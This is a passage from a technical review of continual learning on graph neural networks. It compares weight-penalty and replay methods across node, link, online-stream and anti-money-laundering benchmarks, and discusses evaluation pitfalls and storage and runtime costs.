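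GEM also often stopped with a "no solution" error on these datasets, which never happened on nodes. The error more likely came from the numerical solver than from a true lack of solutions, because a step of zero always satisfies GEM's constraints. Zhang and colleagues instead take it to mean that the tasks conflict so much that learning a new one must damage an old one. Severe conflicts may have contributed to the error.

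In the experiments of Ko and colleagues, by contrast, the regularisation methods scored higher than GEM, which uses replay. On graph CIFAR10 with the tag, LwF scored 84.0%, against 86.8% for joint training, and TWP and EWC both scored between 78% and 79%. GEM scored 76.9% and the bare model 64.6%. In a domain-incremental test, where each task covers molecules with similar structures and the model predicts whether they inhibit HIV, EWC had an AUC of 74.1 (out of 100) and GEM 70.7. The standard deviations were about three points, so neither family is clearly ahead.

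One of their tests shows almost nothing about either family of methods. The model has to classify a graph of one hour's taxi traffic in New York as weekday or weekend. The tasks are in chronological order, from 2018 to 2021. All the continual methods scored between 70.6% and 72.0%, while joint training scored 86.3%. Five days in seven are weekdays, so always answering "weekday" would score about 71.4%.

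### How much the order of tasks matters

Most node benchmarks use one fixed order of classes. Wei, De Schepper and Mets (2024), in *Benchmarking Sensitivity of Continual Graph Learning for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, measured the effect of changing it. Each example is a recording of a person moving, stored as a sequence of skeletons whose nodes are joints. The model must classify the action without being told which task it belongs to. They split ten actions from each dataset (all ten in N-UCLA and the first ten in NTU-RGB+D) into five two-class tasks and trained on all 120 task orders.

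For each task, they took the difference between its best and worst final accuracy over the 120 orders, then averaged the five differences.

| | N-UCLA | NTU-RGB+D |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| EWC | 93.9 | 85.4 |
| MAS | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| TWP | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| GEM | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| LwF | 63.2 | 78.4 |
| Replay | 58.2 | 39.5 |

Under EWC, a typical N-UCLA task ended with nearly perfect accuracy in one task order and close to zero in another. This gap mostly reflects how much EWC forgets, since every task comes last in some orders and a model that remembers only its last task would show a gap of nearly 100 points. Replay was the least sensitive to task order on both datasets, but its accuracy on a given task still varied by 40 points or more.

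Wei and colleagues then added 100 random groupings of the ten actions into tasks and measured each action separately. The average range for replay rose to 82.5 points on N-UCLA and 50.5 on NTU-RGB+D. They conclude that a method can be fairly stable for a task as a whole while one of its two classes does badly. But some of the rise is automatic, because the range cannot shrink as more orders are added, and a single class varies more than an average of two.

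With LwF, task order can affect forgetting in ways other than which task comes last. On N-UCLA, LwF forgot most when the tasks with a lot of leg movement came first and those with little came last, and least when the two kinds alternated. This fits Li and Hoiem's warning that LwF may work poorly when tasks have very different inputs.

The study also compares replay and GEM with buffers of the same size, a comparison the larger benchmarks don't make for whole graphs. Replay had clearly higher final accuracy. With ST-GCN, a GNN designed for skeletons, the regularisation methods did no better than the bare model on N-UCLA. These results come from only two datasets with five tasks each.

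### Links between nodes

Ko and colleagues tested two kinds of problem on links. In link classification, the model assigns a class to an existing link. The Bitcoin dataset records how much users of a trading platform trust one another, and the model predicts which of six bands a trust rating falls into. The bands are divided into three tasks of two. In link prediction, the model finds missing links. Wiki-CS contains hyperlinks between computer science articles, divided into 54 tasks by the subfields of the two articles. The collab dataset contains co-authorships between researchers, divided into 50 tasks ordered by year.

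The table gives AP, measured as accuracy for Bitcoin and as Hits@50 for the other two datasets. Hits@50 is the share of true links that the model scores above the 50th-highest-scoring false link.

| | Bitcoin, with tag | Bitcoin, no tag | Wiki-CS | Collab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 64.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 34.7 |
| EWC | 68.2 | 24.2 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MAS | 70.6 | 24.4 | 10.0 | 22.7 |
| TWP | 67.3 | 24.3 | 13.3 | 30.8 |
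| LwF | 70.4 | 24.2 | 6.5 | 34.3 |
| GEM | 70.0 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 38.8 |
| Joint training | 73.5 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 58.8 |

The Bitcoin results follow the pattern for nodes. With the tag, MAS, LwF and GEM are within a point of one another. Without it, the regularisation methods do no better than the bare model, while GEM scores about four points higher.

On collab, EWC finished 11.5 points below the bare model. It forgot much less, with an AF of −5.5 against −24.5, but it averaged only about 29% on each year's links just after learning them, compared with about 59% for the bare model. Ko and colleagues chose EWC's strength from at most two values, and the only value they used on this dataset was 10,000, so a weaker penalty might have done better. GEM's lead over the bare model is within its standard deviation of 6.3 points.

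Across all their problems, Ko and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in intransigence between regularisation and replay. The comparison covers many datasets but only one type of GNN, the GCN.

The best result for EWC on links comes from TransE, a model that is not a GNN. Jhajj and Lin used it in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*. TransE stores one vector for each entity in a knowledge graph and one for each type of relation. It trains them so that, for a true fact such as "Paris, capital of, France", the vector for Paris plus the vector for "capital of" is close to the vector for France. Jhajj and Lin divided the 237 relation types in the FB15k-237 dataset into four tasks. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages a score of 1 when the model ranks the correct entity first, 1/2 when it ranks it second,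 and so on. They report forgetting as the drop in MRR, in points out of 100.

| | Forgetting | Final MRR |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.6 | 0.206 |
| EWC, strength 1 | 7.5 | 0.250 |
| EWC, strength 10 | 6.9 | 0.242 |
| Replay of random facts | 13.8 | 0.196 |
| EWC (strength not stated) and wave-based replay | 9.9 | 0.234 |

EWC cut forgetting by almost half, while replaying random facts was slightly worse than doing nothing. The replay buffer held only 500 of the roughly 68,000 facts in each task. TransE may also suit EWC better than a GNN does, because TransE gives each entity its own weights. The penalty can hold one entity's weights in place while letting another's change, whereas all nodes in a GNN share the same weights.

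Jhajj and Lin then split the same facts at random, so that most relation types appeared in every task. Forgetting without protection fell to 2.8 points because the returning relations protected the old knowledge. EWC at strength 10 raised it to 5.1, although returning classes might be expected to help weight penalties. This is one experiment on one dataset, with four tasks and one embedding model.

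### Nodes with several labels

Old nodes can also return with new labels, since a protein can have several functions and a researcher can work in several fields. *AGALE* (Zhao, Hanjalic and Khosla, 2024) built tasks from three graphs of this kind, PCG (proteins, seven tasks), DBLP (researchers, two tasks) and Yelp (reviewers, 50 tasks). A node joins every task that includes one of its labels. If the model has the task tag, it considers only the labels of that task; otherwise, a node's list of labels grows as tasks arrive. *AGALE* reports results averaged over three random class orders.

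Their score is average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the nodes that have a label above those that don't. The table gives its mean over all tasks, first with the tag and then without it.

| | PCG | DBLP | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 54.3 / 56.7 | 87.5 / 93.2 | 54.9 / 55.8 |
| EWC | 56.2 / 35.1 | 92.3 / 81.9 | 56.5 / 32.3 |
| MAS | 56.3 / 33.0 | 93.9 / 82.8 | 56.1 / 32.1 |
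| LwF | 58.1 / 38.1 | 95.0 / 82.0 | 54.9 / 33.7 |
| ER-GNN | 53.6 / 29.8 | 67.7 / 60.0 | 55.0 / 24.0 |
| Joint training | 22.5 / 22.5 | 85.6 / 85.6 | 13.8 / 13.8 |

Joint training came last on PCG and Yelp. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to label homophily, the overlap between the labels of linked nodes. On Yelp it is 0.22 in the full graph but averages 0.75 in the separate tasks, because each task leaves out the other labels and the nodes that have only those labels. Message passing within a task therefore mixes in less misleading information.

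The scoring probably matters at least as much. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of nodes with the label. A Yelp node has 9.4 of the 100 labels on average, so the random baseline for joint training is about 9%. In a task with two labels, every node has at least one of them, so the baseline is at least 50%. The scores of about 55% on Yelp with the tag are therefore not far above a random ranking, and EWC's lead of 1.6 points over the plain GCN is weak evidence of an advantage.

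Without the tag, the plain GCN beat every method meant to prevent forgetting, and it beat EWC by 11 to 24 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that old labels return as targets in later tasks, which reduces forgetting. That would explain why the plain GCN forgets little, but EWC trains on the same targets and should benefit too. Either the penalties were much too strong or the plain GCN's scores are not comparable with the others.

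ER-GNN was last among the continual methods in five of the six comparisons. Zhao and colleagues blame this on storing nodes without their neighbours. But on DBLP with the tag, ER-GNN's average over the tasks, each measured just after it was learned, was only about 80%, compared with about 95% for the plain GCN. Its buffer is empty during the first of the two tasks, so replay seems to have interfered mainly with learning the second. A poor balance between stored and new nodes could cause this interference even if the stored nodes kept all their neighbours.

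## Experiments on continuous streams and on graphs that changed over real time

Most of the experiments so far train the model on one complete task at a time until it has learned that task. EWC and ER-GNN also use the boundary between tasks, EWC to compute its importance scores and ER-GNN to choose which nodes to store. A growing citation network has no such boundaries. Papers arrive one by one, biology papers appear while physics papers keep coming, and a user may want a prediction at any time.

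### Nodes that arrive in small batches

The benchmark in *Online Continual Graph Learning* streams nodes in batches of 10 on smaller graphs and 50 on larger ones. The model trains on each batch once, or five times in a row if that works better, and then discards it, apart from any nodes that go into a buffer. Nodes still arrive two classes at a time, so AP and AF keep their usual meaning, but the model gets no signal when the classes change. It adds an output when a new class appears. Edges to earlier nodes and those nodes' features remain available, but the nodes' labels do not.

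The two-hop neighbourhood of a single Reddit batch can cover most of the graph, so the benchmark samples 10 neighbours per node, or 25 on Reddit, to limit the computation per update.

The methods also have to be adapted to continuous streams. EWC keeps one set of importance scores, updated as a running average over batches. Replay uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything that has arrived so far. The benchmark leaves out ER-GNN's selection rules and CaT's condensation because both need a complete task.

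The settings for each method come from roughly the first 20% of the tasks, much as they would on a live stream.

After every batch, the benchmark measures average accuracy on validation nodes. The mean of these measurements is the average anytime performance (AAP):

$$\mathrm{AAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{AP}_t$$

where $n$ is the number of batches and $\mathrm{AP}_t$ is the average performance after batch $t$. The table gives AP at the end of the stream, then AAP. The buffers held 4,000 nodes on CoraFull and Amazon Computers and 16,000 on Arxiv and Reddit.

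| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 12.6 / 22.0 | 4.7 / 11.9 | 12.6 / 35.8 | 20.5 / 42.8 |
| EWC | 28.1 / 43.2 | 4.8 / 12.4 | 4.3 / 19.5 | 14.9 / 40.3 |
| MAS | 8.4 / 37.3 | 3.4 / 12.5 | 10.2 / 31.7 | 12.7 / 44.7 |
| TWP | 14.0 / 23.1 | 4.7 / 12.2 | 12.8 / 35.6 | 19.8 / 43.7 |
| Replay, random nodes | 20.7 / 39.5 | 23.4 / 41.1 | 22.3 / 42.9 | 38.5 / 59.0 |
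| A-GEM | 40.5 / 47.6 | 17.2 / 29.1 | 58.1 / 64.6 | 38.5 / 58.5 |
| SSM | 23.2 / 36.1 | 31.3 / 48.0 | 50.5 / 72.6 | 70.5 / 80.1 |
| PDGNN | 38.5 / 55.6 | 35.9 / 49.7 | 54.0 / 74.6 | 68.9 / 79.9 |
| Joint training | 67.6 | 58.6 | 90.0 | 83.1 |

Replay methods do best, as they did on the split benchmarks without task tags, and the methods that store neighbourhood information lead overall. EWC clearly beats fine-tuning only on CoraFull, where it also beats plain replay and SSM. But fine-tuning did unusually badly there, averaging only about 44% on each task just after learning it, compared with about 88% for A-GEM and PDGNN. EWC's 15-point gain is therefore partly due to the baseline having learned the tasks poorly.

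EWC's result on Reddit shows the risk of choosing the penalty strength early. EWC forgot much less than the bare model, with an AF of −11.5 against −85.6, but its accuracy just after learning each task averaged about 15%, against 94% for the bare model. A strength that suited the first four tasks apparently left the model almost unable to learn the other sixteen.

Methods can also rank differently on AAP than on their final scores. On Reddit, A-GEM finished four points ahead of PDGNN, but A-GEM's AAP was ten points lower. PDGNN would have been the better choice for a user who needed predictions throughout the stream.

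All the methods did badly on Roman Empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article in which linked words usually belong to different classes. PDGNN was best at 14.2%, compared with 39.5% for joint training. When a word arrives, many of its eventual neighbours belong to classes that have not appeared yet, so its neighbourhood later changes a great deal.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning*, the same group (Donghi, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) then set the message-passing weights at random, froze them, and trained only a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. The classifier keeps a running average of the vectors in each class, so training on biology papers does not change the average for physics papers. It also keeps one covariance matrix shared by all classes.

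They bound the rise in the loss on an old node by the sum of the changes in its neighbourhood, in the message-passing weights and in the classifier. Freezing the message-passing weights removes the change in them, and the running averages make the change in the classifier smaller as examples accumulate, but the change in the neighbourhood remains. Across seven benchmarks this method generally beat existing methods, by up to 30%, without a buffer, and often came close to joint training. A frozen network should not do this well if structural shift caused most of the forgetting, so changes in the weights are probably the larger cause on most of these graphs.

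### Blending one task into the next

The online benchmark hides the task boundaries but still switches abruptly from one pair of classes to the next. *DRIFT* blends them. Each task $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ somewhere along the stream, and its share of batch $t$ is

$$\alpha_k(t) = \frac{w_k(t)}{\sum_j w_j(t)}, \qquad w_k(t) = e^{-(t-\mu_k)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

As $\sigma$ increases, the switches between tasks go from nearly sharp to long overlaps. Suppose three tasks are centred on batches 50, 150 and 250, and the first contains physics and chemistry while the second contains biology and mathematics. At batch 80 with $\sigma = 10$, practically every paper comes from the first task. With $\sigma = 50$, the three tasks' shares are 69%, 31% and 0.3%, so a batch of 10 has about seven papers from the first task and three from the second. The network therefore trains on physics and biology side by side,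 which never happens in the usual class-incremental benchmarks.

*DRIFT* measures how smooth the transitions between tasks are with an overlap index, the fraction of batches in which no task's share reaches a chosen threshold. It measures accuracy under smooth transitions by the area under the accuracy curve, the mean of the accuracies measured at regular intervals. It calculates AF from each task's peak accuracy.

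All methods use a two-layer GCN, batches of 10 and a single pass. The buffer holds 100 nodes, compared with thousands in the online benchmark. The version of MAS used here is for streams without task boundaries, and it updates the importance scores when a detector based on the training loss triggers. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve on CoraFull, then AF.

| CoraFull | $\sigma = 3$ (overlap 0.04) | $\sigma = 10$ (0.38) | $\sigma = 20$ (0.92) |
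|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 10.6 / −57.1 | 16.2 / −65.4 | 21.9 / −60.5 |
| MAS | 14.0 / −55.0 | 16.2 / −63.8 | 29.8 / −44.8 |
| Replay, random nodes | 23.8 / −37.6 | 30.0 / −41.6 | 27.8 / −48.0 |
| A-GEM | 21.1 / −38.4 | 23.5 / −53.1 | 29.9 / −53.9 |
| SSM | 13.0 / −49.0 | 19.2 / −65.2 | 25.4 / −58.4 |
| DMSG | 30.3 / −29.6 | 32.1 / −33.2 | 34.1 / −37.6 |

The bare model's score doubled as the overlap grew, because mixed batches already act as a kind of replay. DMSG, which stores diverse nodes and generates synthetic ones, stayed ahead throughout, but its lead over the bare model shrank from 20 points to 12. MAS gained from the overlap and ended level with A-GEM and slightly ahead of plain replay.

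Under smooth transitions, the best method reported in the text of *DRIFT* reaches 34.9% on Arxiv, 34.1% on CoraFull and 39.9% on Reddit, while joint training reaches 71.6%, 86.3% and 98.0%. Part of this gap comes from *DRIFT*'s measure, which averages over the test sets of all tasks, including those that have not started yet. On a stream with sharp switches, a learner that mastered every task and forgot nothing would score only about half as much as joint training.

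*DRIFT* concludes that MAS depends on sharp boundaries. On Arxiv, MAS scored 55.5% under hard transitions but 23.1% under smooth ones. This is plausible because a gradual change produces no clear jump in the loss for the detector to find. On Reddit, MAS scored 21.6% under smooth transitions, below the bare model's 35.3%. With a GAT, its results on Arxiv and CoraFull were identical to the bare model's, which may mean the detector never triggered.

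The numbers for Arxiv are weaker evidence. The 55.5% is final accuracy and the 23.1% is an average over the stream, so they are not directly comparable. The results table also appears to list 38.4% for MAS under smooth transitions on Arxiv, which would make it the best method there. The hard-transition scores look strangely high. On Roman Empire, the bare model scored 49.4% with hard switches but only 18.2% when a tenth of every task's nodes recurred throughout the stream, which ought to be easier. In the online benchmark, which used the same pairs of classes, the bare model scored 8.8% on Roman Empire and MAS scored 3.4% on Arxiv.

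The experiments with recurring nodes are more informative because they report final accuracy and test what happens when old classes return. They spread 10% or 30% of each task's nodes over the whole stream.

| Final accuracy | Arxiv, 10% | Arxiv, 30% | CoraFull, 10% | CoraFull, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 11.5 | 22.6 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| MAS | 14.1 | 22.5 | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| A-GEM | 15.6 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 32.6 |
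| Replay, random nodes | 22.0 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 49.0 |
| Joint training | 71.6 | 71.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

Returning classes did not help the weight penalty, MAS, more than they helped replay. MAS gained no more than the bare model did, and replay gained the most on CoraFull. On Arxiv, though, replay's lead over the bare model fell from 10.5 points to 5.5. On Reddit with 30% recurring nodes, the bare model beat replay, 79.1% to 74.0%.

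MAS ran at a regularisation strength of 0.5, the value in its original code, which may not suit these graphs. SSM did poorly in most of these tests, and *DRIFT* attributes this to SSM's reliance on task partitions. Another possible reason is the small buffer of 100 nodes. SSM can store up to 30 neighbours with each node, and if these count towards the limit, it has only a few labelled examples to replay.

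### Graphs with real dates

*DRIFT* still builds its streams from static graphs, whereas Ko and colleagues use nine scenarios in which real dates define the tasks. The data include papers, co-authorships, questions on a help forum, check-ins at places, film ratings, trust between Bitcoin traders, taxi traffic and posts on Twitter. No method had a higher AP than the bare model in all nine scenarios.

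On Arxiv, with 24 tasks ordered by year of publication, there was hardly any forgetting. The last column is the accuracy just after learning each year's papers, calculated from AP and AF.

| Arxiv by year | AP | AF | Initial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 62.8 | +4.9 | 58 |
| LwF | 63.9 | +4.4 | 60 |
| EWC | 61.3 | +8.4 | 53 |
| MAS | 58.8 | +11.6 | 48 |
| TWP | 59.3 | +3.9 | 56 |
| GEM | 65.4 | +13.6 | 52 |
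| ER-GNN | 69.6 | +9.5 | 60 |
| ContinualGNN | 67.6 | +7.6 | 60 |
| CaT | 58.8 | +4.0 | 55 |
| Joint training | 73.4 | | |

Every AF is positive, so training on later years improved accuracy on earlier ones. Most subjects continue from year to year, so each year's papers give the model more training on classes it has already learned, and there is little forgetting to prevent.

With their weight penalties, EWC and MAS still classified each new year's papers about 5 and 10 points less accurately than the bare model did, and neither caught up by the end. MAS has the second-highest AF in the table but shares the lowest AP, so AF is a poor way to rank these methods.

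ER-GNN still gained 6.8 points over the bare model, closing about two thirds of the gap to joint training. Since the bare model was not forgetting, the 2,000 stored papers probably helped as extra training data. This benefit differs from the one replay provides on split benchmarks, and it depends on old papers still being good examples of their classes.

### Bitcoin transactions

The Elliptic dataset is a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions linked by payment flows. About 42,000 are labelled licit, 4,545 are labelled illicit, and the rest are unlabelled. *Online Continual Graph Learning* streams the transactions in time order and groups them into ten tasks only for scoring. Because illicit transactions are rare, the score is the F1 of the illicit class, which combines the share of illicit transactions that the model finds with the share of flagged transactions that are illicit.

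| Elliptic | AP | AAP | AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 51.3 | 43.8 | +2.4 |
| EWC | 51.1 | 43.7 | +2.1 |
| TWP | 51.1 | 43.7 | +2.3 |
| Replay, random nodes | 43.9 | 44.6 | −8.0 |
| A-GEM | 47.1 | 44.4 | −3.3 |
| SSM | 24.5 | 29.9 | −17.6 |
| PDGNN | 49.9 | 51.5 | −12.5 |
| Joint training | 72.0 | | |

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on the split datasets. No method beat fine-tuning, and the replay methods did worse than the regularisation methods, though PDGNN was close. *Online Continual Graph Learning* attributes the replay methods' results to overfitting on their buffers. EWC and MAS have the same AP, AAP and AF to two decimal places, including the standard deviations, which suggests either a copying error or penalties too weak to have an effect.

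PDGNN's AAP is almost eight points above the bare model's because PDGNN led for most of the stream, though it dropped at the end. Weber and colleagues, who published the Elliptic data, noted that a dark market suddenly closed at time step 43 of 49, after which every method they tried did badly. The closure may explain PDGNN's late drop. Replay might well have won if the stream had stopped a little earlier.

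A small study on four streaming graphs also favours regularisation, though not by much once its measures are taken into account. *Condensation-Concatenation Framework for Dynamic Graph Continual Learning* (Yan and Yuan, 2025) compared TWP with ContinualGNN, which combines replay with a weight penalty. TWP had the higher mean accuracy on Arxiv (77.6% against 43.5%), the much larger citation network Paper100M (73.9% against 36.5%) and Elliptic (98.1% against 93.1%). ContinualGNN had the higher mean accuracy on DBLP (60.7% against 49.4%).

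They define forgetting as the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly after one task and wrongly after the next. This suits a growing graph because it counts old nodes that become misclassified through either new edges or new weights. On Arxiv, forgetting was 4.1% for TWP and 31.5% for ContinualGNN.

Their comparison does not include a bare model, so it cannot show whether TWP prevented any forgetting. Ko and colleagues also found the opposite order on Arxiv by year, with ContinualGNN 8.3 points ahead of TWP. The 98.1% on Elliptic is not very impressive either. Only 2.2% of all its transactions are labelled "illicit", so if the unlabelled ones count as licit, a model that classified every transaction as licit would score 97.8%.

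### Detecting money laundering

Banks have reason to want continual learning on graphs because they screen millions of payments, cannot feasibly retrain their models from scratch each time, and face regulation that limits how long they may keep the data. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* tests the remedies for forgetting on Elliptic and on simulated payments from IBM.

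The IBM data have about 5.1 million payments between 515,000 accounts, and 0.1% of the payments are laundering. The experiments use the 62% of laundering payments that follow one of eight known patterns, such as a cycle that returns money to its source. The first task contains the legitimate payments and one pattern, and each later task adds another pattern. The experimenters chose the order of the patterns, so this is a class-incremental benchmark and not a stream ordered by date.

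With five passes over the data per task, AP was 12.2% for the bare model, between 13% and 14.3% for EWC, MAS, TWP and LwF, and 20.7% for GEM. GEM's AF was −22.8, against −62.7 or worse for the others. GEM was also the best method on average across all settings tested, and the review concludes that replay suits this problem best. As before, GEM's results are weak evidence about ordinary replay.

The scores are also too low for any of these models to be useful. A model that always answers "legitimate" gets an AP of about 12.5%, or one task in eight, because it is nearly perfect on the first task and useless on the others. A model that recognises only the newest pattern gets about the same AP. After five passes per task, all the methods except GEM labelled almost every payment as laundering, and their final F1 over all payments was 0.0002 or less. GEM reached 0.28, but a model that always answered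 "legitimate" would exceed 0.99.

Accuracy on Elliptic is hard to interpret for a similar reason. With seven tasks and ten passes per task, AP was 90.8% for the bare model, 91.6% for EWC, 90.0% for MAS and 91.8% for GEM. The measure is micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when there are two classes. Since 90.2% of the labelled transactions are licit, a model that labelled every transaction licit would score about 90%. All four models score close to that, so differences of a point or so between them do not establish a ranking.

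The number of tasks mattered more than the method. When each of the 49 time steps in the same transactions was treated as a task, EWC fell to 79.8% and TWP to 73.6%, while the bare model scored 89.1%. Neither method forgot much, with AFs of −1.0 and +0.1, but both had trouble learning, probably because 49 penalties accumulated and left the weights little room to change. Real-time data are not already divided into tasks, so somebody has to decide how often to update the importance scores, and that choice alone can reduce performance by more than ten points.

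### Recommendation and traffic

Recommendation and traffic forecasting are two other natural uses. *Online Continual Graph Learning* cites GraphSAIL, a method for updating recommender systems as new interactions arrive, and TrafficStream, which forecasts traffic flow on streaming data. Ko and colleagues' film-rating and check-in problems are also of this kind, each with ten tasks in chronological order.

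Old data probably lose their value gradually in these settings. Someone who starts watching documentaries may still like the comedies they rated five years ago, though perhaps less. This gradual change resembles the smooth transitions of *DRIFT* more than a switch between unrelated classes. A road network also has daily and seasonal cycles, so last December's traffic may be a better guide to this December than last month's.

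The experiments above all use recorded or simulated data and mostly leave out the problems of a live system, such as labels that arrive weeks late. A bank, for example, may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation.

### Do old tasks still matter?

Whether forgetting does harm depends on what data the model will still be used to classify. A library that classifies its whole collection needs correct labels for papers from 1999 as much as for this year's, so AP, which weights all tasks equally, is a reasonable measure. A bank that screens today's payments doesn't need to classify those from 2015 again, so its old tasks matter only if old patterns return.

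Old patterns may well return. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* argues that if a model forgets old tactics, launderers can evade it by rotating between them. Ko and colleagues similarly point out that seasons can make a future snapshot of a graph resemble a past one. Neither study tests this directly, though the anti-money laundering review lists rotating patterns as future work.

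There is some contrary evidence. On Elliptic, the jointly trained model did slightly worse on the full test set than the bare model, LwF, MAS and GEM, and the review suggests that the closure of the dark market made the older data misleading. This evidence is weak because the scores are so close to what a constant answer would get, and because joint training was far ahead in the online benchmark, which used the F1 of the illicit class. The review also describes work on credit card fraud by Lebichot and colleagues, in which plain fine-tuning seemed to avoid forgetting better than replay or EWC.

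Suppose payments with a certain pattern of amounts were nearly always illicit while a dark market was open and nearly always innocent after it closed. Replaying examples from before the closure would keep training the network to flag these payments, while new data would train it not to. EWC would cause the same conflict by holding the weights near the values learned before the closure. The old labels are still correct for the old payments, so dropping the obsolete rule would count as forgetting under AF, even though the bank would want it dropped. Giving the network the date as a feature might let it keep both rules.

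Replay is easier to correct in this situation because an operator can delete stored examples older than a certain age, which data retention limits may require anyway. With EWC, an operator can drop an old task's penalty only if the penalties are stored separately. Online EWC merges them into one running average, so an operator can't remove the penalty from a single period.

Rankings from split benchmarks may not carry over to real streams. Replay has a large lead in those benchmarks because old classes vanish completely from training, yet the final test covers all of them. When old classes keep appearing, a model without either method already gets most of the rehearsal that replay would provide. Replay's lead then falls to about 7 points on Arxiv by year and disappears on Elliptic. Weight penalties still trail replay on Arxiv because they slow learning even when there is little forgetting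 to prevent.

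## Measurements of memory and running time, and methods that store no past data

Replay does best when old classes disappear from the stream and the model has no task label, but an organisation must store old data, have the right to keep them and use computing time to process them. EWC needs no old data, but its saved weights and importance scores take up memory, sometimes more than a replay buffer would.

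### How much a larger buffer helps

In Zhou and Cao's experiments on Cora, forgetting disappeared once the buffer held all 20 labelled nodes per class. That buffer holds the entire training set, so it saves no storage.

*Online Continual Graph Learning* compares buffers of 1,000 and 4,000 nodes on its smaller graphs, and adds a 16,000-node buffer on Arxiv and Reddit. Only SSM with ordinary replay improved consistently and substantially with a larger buffer, probably because the neighbours it stores take up most of a small buffer. PDGNN, which stores one vector per node, did well even with small buffers.

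The largest buffers held a large share of the training set, which was 60% of the nodes. A buffer of 4,000 nodes held about a third of the training set on CoraFull and almost half on Amazon Computers, while one of 16,000 held 16% on Arxiv and 12% on Reddit. The replay scores from this benchmark in the previous section all come from these largest buffers, so scores should be lower, at least for SSM, in an application that can store only 1% of its data.

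A larger buffer does not necessarily make training slower. In the online benchmark, each update replays only a sample of the buffer, because replaying the whole buffer after every 10 nodes would take too long. Offline methods usually process all of it at every step.

The benchmark also allows a separate store, with no size limit, to hold the whole graph so that new nodes can receive messages from old ones. A buffer limit of 1,000 nodes therefore restricts how many old labels the model can reuse, but the system may still store every old node.

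### Storage for a buffer and for EWC

The table compares the features stored in the buffers from Yuan and colleagues' survey with what EWC would store for their network, a two-layer GCN with 256 hidden units. The buffers held up to 50 or 100 nodes per class. The last three columns are in millions of numbers.

| | Buffer nodes (at most) | Share of training set | Buffer | EWC, one penalty per task | EWC, merged penalty |
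|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | 3,500 | 29% | 30.5 | 157 | 4.5 |
| Citeseer | 300 | 15% | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Arxiv | 4,000 | 4% | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Reddit | 4,000 | 3% | 2.4 | 6.6 | 0.33 |
| Products | 4,600 | 0.3% | 0.46 | 1.7 | 0.07 |

On CoraFull, the first layer has 8,710 × 256 weights and the second has 256 × 70, about 2.25 million in total. EWC stores an importance score and an old value for each weight, or 4.5 million numbers per task. With a separate penalty for each of the 35 tasks, it stores 157 million numbers, which is more than the 103 million in the features of all 11,900 or so training papers that it is meant to avoid storing.

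Merging the penalties into one running sum cuts the total to 4.5 million, about a seventh of the buffer's size, but makes it impossible to drop an old task's penalty. Even the merged version takes more space than the buffer on Citeseer, which has few classes and 3,703 features per paper.

These figures exclude the edges that SSM stores. They also overstate the buffer for citation graphs with word features, because most papers contain few of the listed words and a program need not store the zeros. At four bytes per number, the CoraFull buffer takes about 122 MB and the largest EWC figure is about 630 MB. These amounts are small, so storage alone is a weak reason to choose one method over the other at this scale.

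### Training time and running out of memory

Yuan and colleagues also measured training time, with the task tag, on CoraFull, Arxiv and Products. On CoraFull, EWC and TPP, which stores no old nodes, each finished in under 100 seconds. SSRM took about 1,860 seconds because its penalty compares every pair of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the work. CaT, which ran 1,000 random networks, was also slow.

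PUMA is meant to avoid retraining, but it took longer than joint training on Arxiv even though it ran only 100 random networks. If the comparison is with a single round of joint training, PUMA may still take less time than retraining after every task. Retraining after each of 20 equal tasks would process about ten times as much data as one final round.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AL-GNN*, timed a wider set of methods without the task tag. Half of the classes arrive in the first session and the rest one at a time. Times are in seconds.

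| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 309 | 90 | 1,213 |
| EWC | 393 | 96 | 1,208 |
| MAS | 315 | 75 | 1,165 |
| TWP | 383 | 105 | 863 |
| ER-GNN | 318 | 74 | 1,188 |
| CaT | 324 | 97 | 1,158 |
| GEM | 1,970 | 498 | 4,580 |
| AL-GNN | 7 | 28 | 28 |

ER-GNN took about as long as the bare model on all three datasets, so replay is not always slow. EWC took 23% longer than ER-GNN on CoraFull. GEM, which computes an extra gradient for every past task, took four to six times as long as the bare model.

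CaT's times in this experiment conflict with those in the survey. It scored 3.9% on CoraFull here, against 76.3% in the survey, so it probably ran with much lighter settings. The two studies also used different graphics cards and training lengths, so only ratios within each study are very informative.

Several methods in the survey ran out of memory on a 48 GB card. TWP and SSRM failed on Reddit and Products when the model had the task tag, and PUMA failed on Products. EWC, ER-GNN, SSM, CaT and PDGNN finished on every dataset. The failures were caused by the memory needed during training, not the amount of data kept between tasks. TWP, for example, stores no old nodes, but it has to track interactions along individual edges, and Reddit has 115 million edges. All of these runs loaded the whole graph at once, so training on smaller pieces might have avoided some of the failures.

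### Reasons not to keep old data

Ordinary replay needs so little memory and running time on these graphs that the stronger objections to it are legal and ethical. Yuan and colleagues list privacy as a weakness of experience replay, and Chen and colleagues add that replay may violate limits on data retention. In many cases, European Union data protection law also lets people demand that a company erase their data.

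Replay makes erasure easier in one respect, because the company knows which records it holds. With ER-GNN, it can delete the person's node from the buffer. With SSM, it must also look for the person in the stored neighbourhoods of other nodes. With PDGNN, it would have to recompute the stored vectors of the person's neighbours, because the person's features are mixed into them.

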